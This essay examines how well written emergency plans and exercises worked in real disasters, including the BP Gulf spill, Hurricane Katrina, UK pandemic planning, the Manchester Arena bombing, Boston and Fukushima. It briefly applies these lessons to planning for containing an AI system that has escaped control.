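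Organisations write fantasy documents because someone demands a plan. A regulator may refuse a licence without an evacuation plan, and a company that admitted it could not clean up a large spill might lose permission to drill. The plan's main purpose is therefore met once the regulator approves it. Since its flaws cause no trouble until an emergency, it can survive for years without anyone inside the organisation complaining.

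A reader can often spot a fantasy plan before an emergency by asking whether anyone has carried out its central task at the planned scale, and whether the people and equipment exist, are close enough and have been paid for. It also helps to ask the people who would carry out the plan whether they recognise it. The same questions should be asked of a plan for containing an AI system that has escaped human control, since planners have so little experience to draw on. A plan for something new isn't necessarily a fantasy, but an honest one would state what the planners don't know how to do.

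US regulators had accepted BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, even though it contained basic factual errors. The nearly 600-page plan listed walruses and sea otters among the wildlife at risk, although neither lives in the Gulf, and its expert contacts included a scientist who had died several years earlier. Some plans that the same contractor prepared for other large oil companies also mentioned walruses.

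The mention of walruses in BP's plan was embarrassing, but the figures for recovering oil mattered more. BP stated that it could collect about 490,000 barrels a day, at least eight times the perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 that the well released daily. By the US government's estimate, about 4.9 million barrels escaped over 87 days, and skimming vessels collected about 3% of it. They recovered roughly 150,000 barrels in the whole response, less than a third of the plan's figure for a single day. BP had in effect counted what its equipment could process, but the difficulty was finding thick oil on open water and reaching it.

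BP also had no equipment ready to seal a blown-out well some 1,500 metres below the surface. McEntire and colleagues use the case to show the value of improvisation, because engineers had to invent a way of capping the well. The case also shows the drawback of improvising, because oil kept flowing while they worked. Oil companies later built capping equipment and kept it ready on the Gulf coast, which they could have done before 2010.

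### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Planners can also foresee a disaster quite accurately and still fail to prepare for it. In July 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an exercise about a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving storm pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded the city at least ten feet deep, and killed about 60,000 people. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

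The prediction was wrong in some ways. Published counts of Katrina's dead range from about 1,400 to just over 1,800. The exercise assumed that only about a third of residents would leave in time, but most did, and much of the water came through collapsed floodwalls rather than over the top of them. Still, a planner who prepared for Pam would have prepared for a flooded city with tens of thousands of people stranded in it, which is what happened.

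By January 2005 the participants had a draft plan for southeast Louisiana that covered search and rescue, shelter and medical care, but they had not finished some sections, including the one on transport. New Orleans had its own plan, which McEntire and colleagues describe as very detailed, and its planners knew that around 100,000 residents had no car. But the city had not arranged for enough drivers to evacuate them by bus.

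Officials had sought funds for catastrophe planning in New Orleans for about five years before FEMA paid for the exercise, and follow-up workshops were then delayed. Senators investigating the disaster heard that one was delayed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. That sum is tiny compared with the cost of Katrina, but nobody can know whether the workshop would have led officials to arrange any buses.

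Some of the preparation was used. After Hurricane Ivan caused huge traffic jams in September 2004, state officials redesigned their plan for running every lane of the main highways outward, and more than a million people left the region before Katrina. Rescue teams took people to high ground and then to medical triage sites, much as participants in the Pam exercise had planned. There was very little preparation for people without cars. The state transport department had taken responsibility for their evacuation a few months earlier, but its head later admitted doing nothing about it. Hundreds of parked school buses flooded, and FEMA's buses did not start moving large numbers of people from the Superdome stadium until about three days after the storm.

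So the preparations that worked were those an agency had the means and the responsibility to carry out. A finished chapter on transport might have made the lack of drivers more obvious, but it would not have supplied any.

### The UK's influenza plan

The UK government's 2011 pandemic strategy was written for influenza. In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal set in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities would not cope, and listed 22 lessons. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. That failure and the neglect of Cygnus would have needed different remedies, though critics often treat them as one.

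The strategy itself was flawed because it was written for the wrong disease. Planners expected a new influenza virus to spread too fast to stop, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. They relied on antiviral drugs and, later, a vaccine. The stockpiled influenza drugs did not work against the coronavirus, and slowing its spread required testing, contact tracing and isolation on a scale the UK had no system for. Officials gave up on tracing every contact in March 2020 because they did not have enough tests.

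Officials could have foreseen this problem, too. Earlier in 2016 they had held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Participants discussed protective equipment, contact tracing and isolation, but the 2011 national strategy did not change. Quarantelli had warned against writing separate plans for separate hazards. He thought the type of hazard mattered less than how fast it arrives, how long it lasts and whether anyone can control it. A strategy based on those properties might have covered how to respond to a virus whose spread people could slow.

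The government also failed to fix gaps it knew about. Cygnus participants had found that social care, which includes care homes, would struggle to take in patients whom hospitals needed to discharge. That would be true in almost any severe pandemic, and it became a serious problem in 2020. By June of that year, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. One reason was that it had moved staff from pandemic planning to another kind of emergency planning, preparing to leave the European Union without a deal.

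If ministers had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, care homes would probably have been better prepared, but the country would still have lacked mass testing. A better strategy would not have prepared care homes or provided mass testing if nobody had acted on it. Some of the influenza work was still useful, as officials adapted the emergency legislation they had drafted after Cygnus for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

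In *Emergency preparedness planning*, a study of two rural counties in Ohio, staff at local organisations reported plans that were out of date or that they could not find. Several found the plans useless against COVID-19 because the protocols covered natural or short disasters, and the pandemic lasted much longer.

### What a document can do

One reason to write plans down is that they remain available when an experienced employee dies, resigns or is on holiday. Dennis Sullivan, the fire chief of San Francisco, had worked out how to fight a great fire with water pumped from the bay if the city's supply failed, but apparently he told nobody. The earthquake of April 1906 sent brick smokestacks through his roof and fatally injured him, and the city burned. Auf der Heide notes that no one can know whether Sullivan's ideas would have worked, but if he had written them down, others could have consulted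 them after he was injured.

A written plan can also prevent arguments during an emergency about who is in charge. It does this best when it names positions and deputies. After a 1983 earthquake in Coalinga, California, the city's information director dug through the rubble of the office for the county plan. Its first instruction was to find the incident commander, who was supposed to be the fire chief, but the chief was out of town.

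The remaining argument for written plans is that someone who can look up a telephone number or the next step of a routine has more time to think about whatever is new. Quarantelli's distinction suggests that plans should mostly cover the response demands, which recur. He prefers general principles to detail, because details go out of date and make everything look equally important. Responders still have to improvise, as New York officials did when they set up a new emergency centre after the September 11 attacks destroyed theirs. The argument that plans free up time to think is plausible, but the disaster researchers support it with cases and reasoning more than with measurements.

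Mississauga, near Toronto, is the best of those cases. In November 1979 a derailed train leaked chlorine, and the authorities evacuated 220,000 people, including the patients of three hospitals. The regional police had a good plan, and officers had to know it to pass their promotion exams. Auf der Heide credits the officers' training and experience as well as the planning, so we can't attribute the successful response to the written plan alone, although the exams depended on having one.

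Rewriting the plan alone would have fixed some of these failures. A better plan would have put casualties on the ground floor of the hospital with the slow elevators and named a deputy for Coalinga's information director. Rewriting would not have helped when two skywalks collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, because the city's plan already called for triage tags and identification armbands, but none were available that night. The failures in New Orleans were mostly of the same kind as Kansas City's. The UK needed both a different strategy and the money and staff to carry it out.

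BP's plan is harder to classify. Honest recovery figures would not have removed any more oil from the sea in 2010. But if BP had published them in 2009, the regulator might have refused permission to drill or required capping equipment first. A bad plan can cause a shortage of resources, because people who believe they are prepared stop asking for them. McEntire and colleagues describe community leaders who, when asked whether they are ready, answer that they have a plan.

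## Do exercises improve the response to a real emergency?

At 22:31 on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked people leaving a concert at the Manchester Arena in England. The attack killed 22 people and physically injured 237, of whom 111 went to hospital. The region's health services had rehearsed for roughly this kind of attack eight weeks earlier, and the police, fire and ambulance services had also rehearsed for one. The hospitals mostly coped well, but the rescue at the scene went badly, so the response provides evidence both for and against exercises.

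### Two rehearsals in March

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March 2017, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders from health organisations in the region. They talked through an invented disaster in which two simultaneous incidents caused about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was operation-based and ran in real time. Its scenario was a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff chose a hospital for each simulated patient and sent the details ahead, and hospital staff practised sorting the patients and planning their care.

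Both exercises tested a draft plan that set in advance how many casualties, and of what kind, each hospital would take at the start of a major incident. Ambulance controllers would not have to phone hospitals to ask which had room, and patients would not all end up at the nearest one, as they do in many disasters. Some hospital staff had worried that their allotted number was too high, until the exercise suggested that they could manage it.

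The plan was still a draft when the bomb went off, but health managers decided to use it anyway. One responder told Skryabina and colleagues, who studied the effect of the two exercises, that nobody would have made that decision without the confidence they had gained from the Socrates exercise.

Staff also changed how they worked. One emergency department moved patients through in one direction and kept injured parents with their children, which nobody there had considered before the exercises. Staff had trouble with blood supply in the exercise and fixed some basic problems afterwards, so on the night they could concentrate on getting blood to patients. Another responder had learned to leave space in the operating theatres for people with head injuries, and was certain that this changed who went to surgery first.

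### What responders said afterwards

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff online between August and December 2017. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from people who had worked on the emergency response in Manchester. Of the 86 people, 36 had taken part in an exercise, three of them in a London exercise. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had attended the exercises Elsa, Socrates or both.

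| Survey question | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| How good was your own training? (average rating) | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| How well did you respond? (average rating) | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| How good was your organisation's command and coordination? (average rating) | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| How good was its external communication? (average rating) | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Was your main role clear? (yes) | 92% | 90% |
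| Did you follow the major incident plan? (yes) | 79% | 79% |

Only the first difference in the table is statistically significant. People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained (*p* = 0.001), and this difference remains significant even after a strict correction for the 18 comparisons of this sort that the researchers made. Without such a correction, one of the 18 could easily have passed the usual test by luck.

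Staff who had taken part in exercises did not report performing better than those who had not. The sample is small, though, and the figures for personal performance are compatible with anything from about a quarter of a point worse to half a point better. The comparison may also miss a benefit, because the two groups worked side by side. One consultant who had taken part in an exercise recalled colleagues saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If participants helped everyone around them, the exercises could have improved the whole response without making much difference between the groups.

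Answers were more favourable when people were asked directly whether an exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the 28 people who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had, compared with only 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Socrates, which was operation-based, may have done better partly because Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most people in the survey had hands-on roles and may have needed different things. A fairer comparison is among the eight people who attended both exercises. Five of them credited Socrates and three credited Elsa, a difference that means very little with so few people.

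There are better reasons to think that the two types serve different purposes. A tabletop exercise is cheap and can skip the hours when nothing happens. It also brings together people from different organisations who would otherwise never discuss what each can do, which makes it a sensible way to introduce a new plan. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier research which found that practising under pressure exposed errors that discussion had missed. In a tabletop exercise, a commander only has to say "I would call the ambulance service", whereas in an operation-based exercise they have to make the call and may find that nobody answers.

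### How strong is the evidence from the hospitals?

Nearly all of Skryabina and colleagues' evidence that the exercises improved the response comes from what responders said about themselves and their organisations months later. They call it "strong objective evidence", but self-reports are not objective. Objective evidence might include how many minutes patients waited for a scan or an operation, or how many survived compared with similarly injured patients elsewhere, but the study has no such figures.

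The people who answered may not have been typical either. Organisations passed the survey link to their staff, and staff who had found an exercise a waste of time had less reason to respond. Only 13 of Elsa's 108 participants appear in the results, and no junior doctors took part. Three of the five authors worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that delivered them.

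The claim that the exercises saved lives has the weakest support. In a published extract from one interview, the interviewer is the first to say that the repairs to the blood supply saved lives, and the interviewee agrees. The responder who kept theatre space for head injuries said unprompted that the exercises saved lives. That may well be right, but it still rests on a guess about what would have happened without them.

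Some support comes from people with no stake in the exercises. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, heard from 267 witnesses and reviewed many recordings and documents. Saunders accepted that the draft plan for distributing casualties had worked well. Patients went to the hospital best equipped for their injuries, and staff were waiting for them. His praise counts for more than a participant's because he was mainly looking for what had gone wrong. He was still concerned about how long patients had taken to reach hospital.

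There is good evidence that the plan worked, and believable testimony that people dared to use it because of Socrates. This is a change in behaviour, the third level of the Kirkpatrick scale. It probably also reaches the fourth level, outcomes, since sending patients to the right hospital is itself a better outcome. How many lives it saved, if any, is unknown.

### The rescue at the scene

Unarmed police entered the City Room, the foyer where the bomb had exploded, within about two minutes, and armed officers were in the building about ten minutes later. They soon established that there were no gunmen in the foyer. It should then have been possible to bring in medical help and carry people out on stretchers.

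Instead, only one paramedic was in the City Room during the first 44 minutes, and only three went in at all to treat people there. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters had stretchers and the training to use them, but they took more than two hours to arrive. Saunders concluded that John Atkinson, one of the people who died, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos would have survived too.

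The three services had a shared doctrine for such incidents, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles. Under it, commanders should meet in one place and, until they can, communicate effectively, but they did neither. *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* (Jacques, 2022) lists the lack of a shared meeting point and of a shared radio channel among the main failures. The police commander in the City Room rightly thought it was safe enough for ordinary rescuers to work there, but nobody outside the room asked the commander about this.

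A general lack of practice can't explain this, because Greater Manchester Police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the previous two years. The most important was Exercise Winchester Accord in May 2016, which simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen at the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* quotes a fire service witness who said that fire and ambulance crews were waiting for a call from a police firearms commander or from the Force Duty Officer, the inspector who runs the police response in its early stages. Sky News' *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports evidence that they waited for more than two hours because the police never called them forward.

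Two more warnings followed. The Independent reports that Exercise Sherman, in July 2016, simulated an attack in the City Room itself. It also reports that the inquiry's lawyer said every issue raised by the exercises came up again in some form on the night of the bombing. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) recounts that in November, police inspectors told the force that the Force Duty Officer could be overwhelmed in an attack by roaming gunmen.

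On the night of the bombing, the Force Duty Officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the police response to such an attack, but did not tell the other services. By 22:57 he was hard to reach by phone. Sexton told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had withheld the declaration on purpose, because he feared the other services would stop their staff from going into the City Room. The Independent reports that Saunders nevertheless found that Sexton "simply had too much to do".

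The disagreement affects what the exercises could have achieved. If Sexton was overloaded, the force could have prevented much of the trouble by acting on the lessons of Winchester Accord and giving some of his tasks to others. If he made a deliberate choice, a lighter workload would have made him easier to reach but might not have changed what he told the other services. In its *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022), Greater Manchester Police accepted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have eased the burden on the Force Duty Officer.

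Some of the repairs took very little time once people had decided to make them. A list of improvements published by Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service includes a radio channel shared by the three services, which their control rooms test three times a day, and a dedicated line for the other emergency services to reach the Force Duty Officer. Both were in place by the end of June 2017, within six weeks of the bombing. The Winchester Accord exercise had found the fault a year before the bombing, but nobody had been required to fix it.

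### Why the lessons went missing

Saunders blames weak debriefs for some of the lost lessons, but he also found that the services had not always fixed the faults they did identify. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the inquiry reported that some agencies had no system for making sure staff learned from exercises.

Many of the people who needed the practice had also not attended the exercises. The inquiry found that non-specialist responders had little or no knowledge of the plans for a terrorist attack. It recommended that joint exercises include ordinary ambulance crews and the staff of North West Fire Control, who send out the fire engines. A force can hold many exercises and still leave most of its likely responders without practice if the same specialists attend each time.

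Even the debriefs after the real attack missed important facts. The mayor of Greater Manchester commissioned an early review from Lord Kerslake, a former head of the civil service. The chief constable told Kerslake that the force could show that Sexton had told the other services about Operation Plato. Sexton had not, and the chief constable was repeating what he had been told. Some notes of important phone calls were also wrong, which came out only because the calls had been recorded. The police did not produce training material on how the other services work until February 2021. A deputy chief constable explained the timing by saying that the force had realised how serious the problem was as it looked at the inquiry's evidence.

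Organisations can misunderstand their own response to a bombing for years, so they can certainly misunderstand an exercise, which nobody investigates as closely. Saunders recommended giving commanders devices that record what they say and hear, in exercises as well as real emergencies. Recordings would help most in detecting when two people each believe the other has passed on a message, which is the problem questionnaires are worst at detecting.

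Some witnesses suggested that the fire and ambulance services had been too afraid of risk. Saunders rejected this criticism of the crews, and heard from firefighters who were angry and ashamed that they had been kept away. But some commanders had been wary of the danger to the people they would be sending in. Commanders elsewhere have shown similar caution. In one simulation, only four of 13 command teams sent responders in. The others may have had good reasons to wait, but an unhurried discussion is unlikely to show how commanders will make that choice when they have little information and people are dying. Saunders wanted the services to consider regular training that reproduces the stress and pace of an attack that comes without warning.

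Comparing the hospitals with the scene is not a fair test of the exercises. Hospital staff worked in safe buildings, on tasks close to their daily jobs, and staff at the major trauma centres already practised regularly within their departments. Commanders at the arena had to decide whether there might be a gunman or a second bomb, so the rescue might have gone worse than the hospital care even if everyone had exercised equally well. The two accounts also have opposite biases, because Skryabina and colleagues relied on volunteers who may have liked the exercises, while the inquiry's job was to find failures.

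### How long the benefit lasts

The hospitals were lucky that the emergency came soon after the exercises. Several responders said that the exercises were still fresh in their minds. One panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an action card listing what to do and "fell into training mode". This person didn't know whether that would have happened six months after the exercise. Skryabina and colleagues found little evidence on how long health staff retain what they learn in exercises. But practical skills fade when people seldom use them. For example, hospital staff who learn advanced resuscitation often lose some of the skill within a year.

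NHS England requires hospitals to test their emergency communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year and hold a major live exercise every three years. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast people forget, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose everyone knows their role on the day of a live exercise, and the share who still know it halves every year. After *t* years the share is 2^(−*t*). If the next emergency is equally likely at any time in a cycle of *T* years, the average share who know their role when it comes is:

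(1 − 2^(−*T*)) ÷ (*T* × ln 2)

This gives 42% for a live exercise every three years and 72% for one every year. Eight weeks after an exercise, as in Manchester, the share would be about 90%. On these assumptions, a hospital that exercised every three years could expect less than half the benefit that Manchester's hospitals had, and staff leaving or changing jobs would reduce it further. The halving time is a guess, but if the benefit fades at all, a study of an emergency eight weeks after an exercise will overstate what exercises usually achieve.

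The action card suggests a simple way to slow the loss. It reminded a frightened person of something they had already practised, which is easier than teaching them something new. The inquiry recommended that commanders and control room staff in all three services have action cards, and that the services regularly test the cards in exercises.

### What other studies measure

Wider research on health exercises provides little evidence about real emergencies. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 papers, most of them about drills or full-scale exercises. In those papers, researchers mostly evaluated exercises with questionnaires, debriefings and tests afterwards, which measure satisfaction and learning. Some also observed participants' behaviour. In Israel, for example, observers used a checklist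 to score the protective precautions that health workers took in a bioterrorism drill, but the workers knew it was a drill.

Mahdi and colleagues nevertheless write that there is "no doubt" that such exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response. Their review can't support so much confidence, partly because they excluded papers that focused on responding to disasters rather than preparing for them. They rated 24 of the 29 papers as good, but a well-designed study can still measure something that matters little in an emergency. The review better supports their call for more rigorous evaluation.

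Nobody seems to know what proportion of the faults found in exercises are later fixed. Skryabina and colleagues report that the same lessons recur after exercises and real incidents, which suggests that many faults are not fixed. Counts of completed lessons, like the one for the UK's influenza exercise, Cygnus, are rare, and they give a missing phone number the same weight as a national shortage of care staff.

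*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 experienced health managers in Iran about what goes wrong with exercises. The managers described exercises that nobody evaluated properly or followed with a plan for corrections. They said that some senior people treated a drill as a performance, and that managers changed jobs often and did not pass on what they had learned. Interviews can't show how common each problem is, and some of the obstacles, such as political appointments, may be worse in Iran than elsewhere. But the lack of corrections after exercises was also a problem in Manchester.

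### What makes an exercise useful

Socrates helped more than Winchester Accord because staff could act on what it taught them. The people who ran the blood supply could repair it themselves in the eight weeks before the bombing, and a clinician could decide to use the theatres differently. Winchester Accord was a live mock attack involving several services, and the problems it exposed closely matched the later failures at the arena, so realism alone does not explain which exercises helped. To fix those problems, senior police officers had to decide to relieve the Force Duty Officer, and three services had to agree on a shared radio channel, which each could reasonably think was somebody else's job.

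An exercise involving more than one organisation therefore needs a named person with the authority to get each fault fixed, and then a second exercise to check the fixes. The emergency services in Manchester held one, Exercise Powerhouse, in November 2017. It was unannounced and tested how the police, ambulance and fire services, including the fire control room, would respond in the first stage of a major attack. A test like this should have followed Winchester Accord. For an organisation with a limited budget, running a small exercise, fixing the faults and repeating the exercise would probably be more useful than running one large exercise and writing a long report. An AI developer could do this quite cheaply, for example by checking at an unannounced hour whether staff can reach the person authorised to halt a test, then checking again after fixing any faults.

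## Do relationships and reserves matter more than the plan?

In Manchester, health managers used a plan that was still a draft, because people who had rehearsed it trusted it. Cases like this make it tempting to conclude that the document hardly matters. The argument has three steps:

1. Real emergencies depart from the plan.
2. When they do, responders rely on people they know and on whatever staff and equipment they have.
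3. So relationships and reserves explain good outcomes, and the written plan does not.

Emergencies often depart from plans, as the study of 29 US disasters found. Brett Burdick, who wrote the practitioner's half of the chapter by McEntire and colleagues, replies that responders who follow an existing plan react faster, coordinate better and lose fewer people. But that comparison probably overstates the benefit of plans, because plans are easier to follow when the emergency is mild or familiar.

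The chapter also describes three kinds of improvisation, which differ in how far responders depart from the plan. In reproductive improvisation, the disaster has destroyed something the plan relied on, and responders find another way to get the same result. In adaptive improvisation, they change the plan to suit the situation. In creative improvisation, they have no plan for the problem and have to invent a response.

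### New York loses its emergency centre

On 11 September 2001, New York City's emergency operations centre, where its agencies met to coordinate their work, was at 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated it after the attack, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. According to *Strength of a City*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, officials managed the response without interruption, even though the city's worst-case plans had not covered such a disaster. They worked from a police training facility and later moved to a pier on the Hudson River.

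This was reproductive improvisation. Staff knew what an emergency centre was for and which agencies belonged in it, so they could recreate it somewhere else. The pier was available because the city had arranged to hold a bioterrorism exercise there on 12 September, so staff benefited from preparation for a different emergency as well as from lucky timing.

The evacuation of Lower Manhattan by water fits the argument better. Ferry and tugboat crews began picking people up without a plan, the Coast Guard called for every available boat, and together they moved several hundred thousand people. The crews and the Coast Guard already dealt with each other in the harbour every day, and emergency planning had done little to create that relationship.

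Improvisation may also have increased the death toll at the World Trade Center. McEntire and colleagues ask whether responders added to it by turning up without being summoned or starting work without telling a commander. Commanders had more trouble tracking firefighters who went in on their own. Poor relationships also did harm. The police and fire departments were longtime rivals with separate commands, and warnings from police helicopters about the state of the north tower did not reach the fire chiefs.

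In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf studied how responders improvised, but they still call planning and preparedness the "backbone" of a disaster response. They say creativity helps responders to adapt.

### Commanders and strangers in Boston

On 15 April 2013, a bomb attack near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and sent more than 260 to hospital. *Why Was Boston Strong?* (Leonard, Cole and colleagues, 2014), which draws on interviews with senior commanders from the agencies that responded, credits much of the response's success to relationships the commanders had built over years of joint exercises, winter storms, championship celebrations and earlier marathons. Soon after the explosions, the leaders of at least seven agencies gathered in a hotel. At first they kept getting drawn into the details of their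 own agencies' work, and the governor had to tell them to put down their phones and meet.

Cooperation was much worse among officers who didn't know one another. In the early hours of 19 April, police fought the two bombers on a street in nearby Watertown. Officers from many agencies drove there, often on their own initiative, and left their cars in the road. The driver taking a gravely wounded officer to hospital had to detour several blocks around them. Near the scene, police surrounded a pedestrian and ended up pointing their guns at one another, until a very senior officer took charge. Then a senior officer from another agency, who knew the first from joint training and events, arrived. The two quickly coordinated, and the second moved on to a similar confrontation down the road.

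That evening, a Watertown resident lifted the cover of the boat behind his house, saw the surviving bomber inside and called the police. Officers from many agencies rushed there. One fired, and others joined in. The shooting lasted more than ten seconds, apparently with hundreds of rounds fired, while the incident commander shouted at them to stop. Some officers seemed willing to take orders only from their own superiors, and one group ignored a direct order from a senior officer of another agency.

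Watertown is the best evidence here that acquaintance helps, because commanders who knew one another and officers who didn't responded to the same emergency. But the commanders also had a vehicle to meet in and more time to think, while the officers faced gunfire in the dark. The evidence that the commanders coordinated well also comes mainly from the commanders themselves, who reviewed the researchers' draft findings before publication and may notice their subordinates' mistakes more readily than their own.

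Relationships also weren't the only reason the medical response went well. Hundreds of medical staff were in tents near the explosions, and the city had eight top-level trauma centres. Operating rooms were empty because it was a public holiday, and hospitals had extra staff because they were changing shifts. Those resources would have saved lives even if the commanders hadn't known each other.

A network study could test the effect of acquaintance more directly. Researchers would record which organisations had worked together before an emergency, then check which ones cooperated during it. Even a strong link would not prove that acquaintance led to cooperation, because organisations whose work overlaps meet more often and also have more reason to cooperate. The study would need to compare pairs that needed each other equally but had different amounts of previous contact.

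### South Korea's tests

In 2015, a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. Most of those infected caught it in hospitals. Tests were scarce at first, and patients went from one hospital to another before anyone found out what they had. The government later changed the law so that regulators could quickly authorise a new test during an epidemic.

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had confirmed four cases of COVID-19, health officials met more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests. Regulators authorised the first test on 4 February. By early March, laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day.

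This case supports the claim that reserves matter, although South Korea's reserve was unusual. It consisted of companies able to make tests and a written rule that let people use them. A stockpile of tests was impossible because nobody had seen the virus before. The government had created the rule on purpose after MERS, while the companies existed for commercial reasons. In December 2019, officials and experts also held a tabletop exercise about a family who returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia, and worked out how to test for an unknown coronavirus.

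The United States also had a rule for emergency approvals, but at first it slowed testing. After the government declared a public health emergency, laboratories needed emergency approval before they could use their own tests. The government's test kits were faulty, and regulators did not relax the requirement until 29 February. So South Korea's advantage came as much from how officials used their rule, including their early meeting with the companies, as from having one.

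Being ready to test also didn't provide hospital beds. During the large outbreak in Daegu, some patients died at home while waiting for a bed, and officials had to improvise by moving people with mild symptoms into dormitories. South Korea had few deaths for its size in 2020, but widespread mask-wearing and contact tracing probably contributed too, so we can't tell how many lives the tests saved.

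### Two nuclear plants, one tsunami

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 hit two Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, which were 12 kilometres apart and both owned by TEPCO. Three reactors melted down at Daiichi, but none did at Daini. *How the other Fukushima plant survived* (Gulati, 2014) credits leadership at Daini, where the superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, focused decisions on keeping the reactors cool and intact.

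A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so staff have to cool it until it reaches "cold shutdown", when the cooling water is below 100°C. Cooling it normally takes electricity. The figures in the table come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

| | Daiichi, reactors 1–3 | Daiichi, reactors 5–6 | Daini, reactors 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
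| State before the earthquake | Running | Shut down for inspection | Running |
| Height of the ground | 10 m | 13 m | 12 m |
| Estimated height of the tsunami | 13 m | 13 m | 9 m |
| Power left afterwards | Very little | One diesel generator | One outside power line, batteries and one diesel generator |
| Outcome | Meltdown within 72 hours | Cold shutdown on 20 March | Cold shutdown between 12 and 15 March |

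The middle column is a problem for any explanation based mainly on leadership. Reactors 5 and 6 at Daiichi had the same superintendent as the three that melted down, but one of their generators survived and staff saved both reactors. Those two had already been shut down, which made them easier to save, so this comparison isn't perfect either. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a Japanese industry body compared four plants on the same coast and reached the similar conclusion that the three that avoided a meltdown had all kept some source of power.

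People at Daiichi improvised as well. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) describes workers carrying batteries from cars in the parking lot into the dark plant to get its instruments working. Teams also went to open two valves by hand. One team succeeded, but the other had to turn back because of the radiation.

At Daini, staff could still read their instruments, but three of the four reactors had lost the pumps that carry heat away to the sea. *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011*, a slide presentation by Masuda (2014), describes the repair. Around midnight, workers walked through the flooded, debris-strewn site in the dark, under continuing tsunami alerts, to see what was broken. They then chose which cooling systems to restore first. A military cargo plane brought new motors from Toshiba, and trucks brought others from another TEPCO plant. The maintenance contractors couldn't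 reach the site, so about 200 people, most of them TEPCO staff, laid 9 kilometres of heavy cable within a day, a job that would normally take 20 people more than a month.

The repaired pumps began cooling Daini's reactor 1 about 58 hours after the tsunami. Until then, surviving equipment kept water flowing into the reactor. A repair that quick would have come too late for Daiichi's reactor 1, whose building exploded 24 hours after the tsunami. Surviving power gave Daini's staff time to improvise the repairs that restored cooling. The National Research Council likewise thinks the outcome could have been far worse if Daini had lost all its outside power.

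Daini kept its power because it stood on higher ground and met a lower wave than Daiichi, not because TEPCO had planned better for it. The method TEPCO used in 2002 gave a maximum expected tsunami of 5.7 metres at Daiichi and 5.2 metres at Daini, so the company had not foreseen and prepared for a greater danger at Daini. Daini's staff were also fortunate that the earthquake came on a Friday afternoon, when many of them were at work.

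TEPCO has since prepared for the repair that workers had to improvise. Daini now keeps spare motors, cables and power-supply vehicles, and it has permanent connection points so that workers need to lay less cable. Four teams train once or twice a month to replace motors, repair pumps, connect cables and clear debris. Masuda compares this to carrying a spare tyre and knowing how to fit it.

### Shared equipment for US plants

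US nuclear companies responded to Fukushima with a programme called FLEX. If a disaster disables a plant's permanent safety systems, staff first use whatever still works, then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site. *National SAFER Response Centers*, a white paper on the programme, describes the final phase, in which staff get more equipment from outside until they have restored power and cooling.

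That equipment comes from two shared depots, near Memphis and Phoenix. NS Energy reports that each holds five full sets, four of which are always ready to move, and can deliver to any US plant within 24 hours. Each depot cost about $40 million to set up and costs about $4 million a year to run. Running both costs about $80,000 a year for each of the roughly 100 reactors operating when the depots opened, which is very little compared with the cost of a meltdown.

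The depots depend on a lot of planning. NEI Nuclear Notes (2016), the blog of the industry's trade association, explains that companies agreed on standard pump and cable connections, hired a delivery firm in advance, and wrote a playbook for each site. Without the standard connections, a generator could arrive on time but not fit the plant's equipment.

Nobody has yet had to rely on the whole system to prevent a meltdown in a real disaster. Staff from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, watched two demonstrations in July 2014 and concluded that the depots and their procedures would let plants comply with the rules, according to an NRC article reprinted in Kearney (2014). Under the NRC's *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies Order*, inspectors check the programme every three years and alternate between the depots, so they visit each one only every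 six years.

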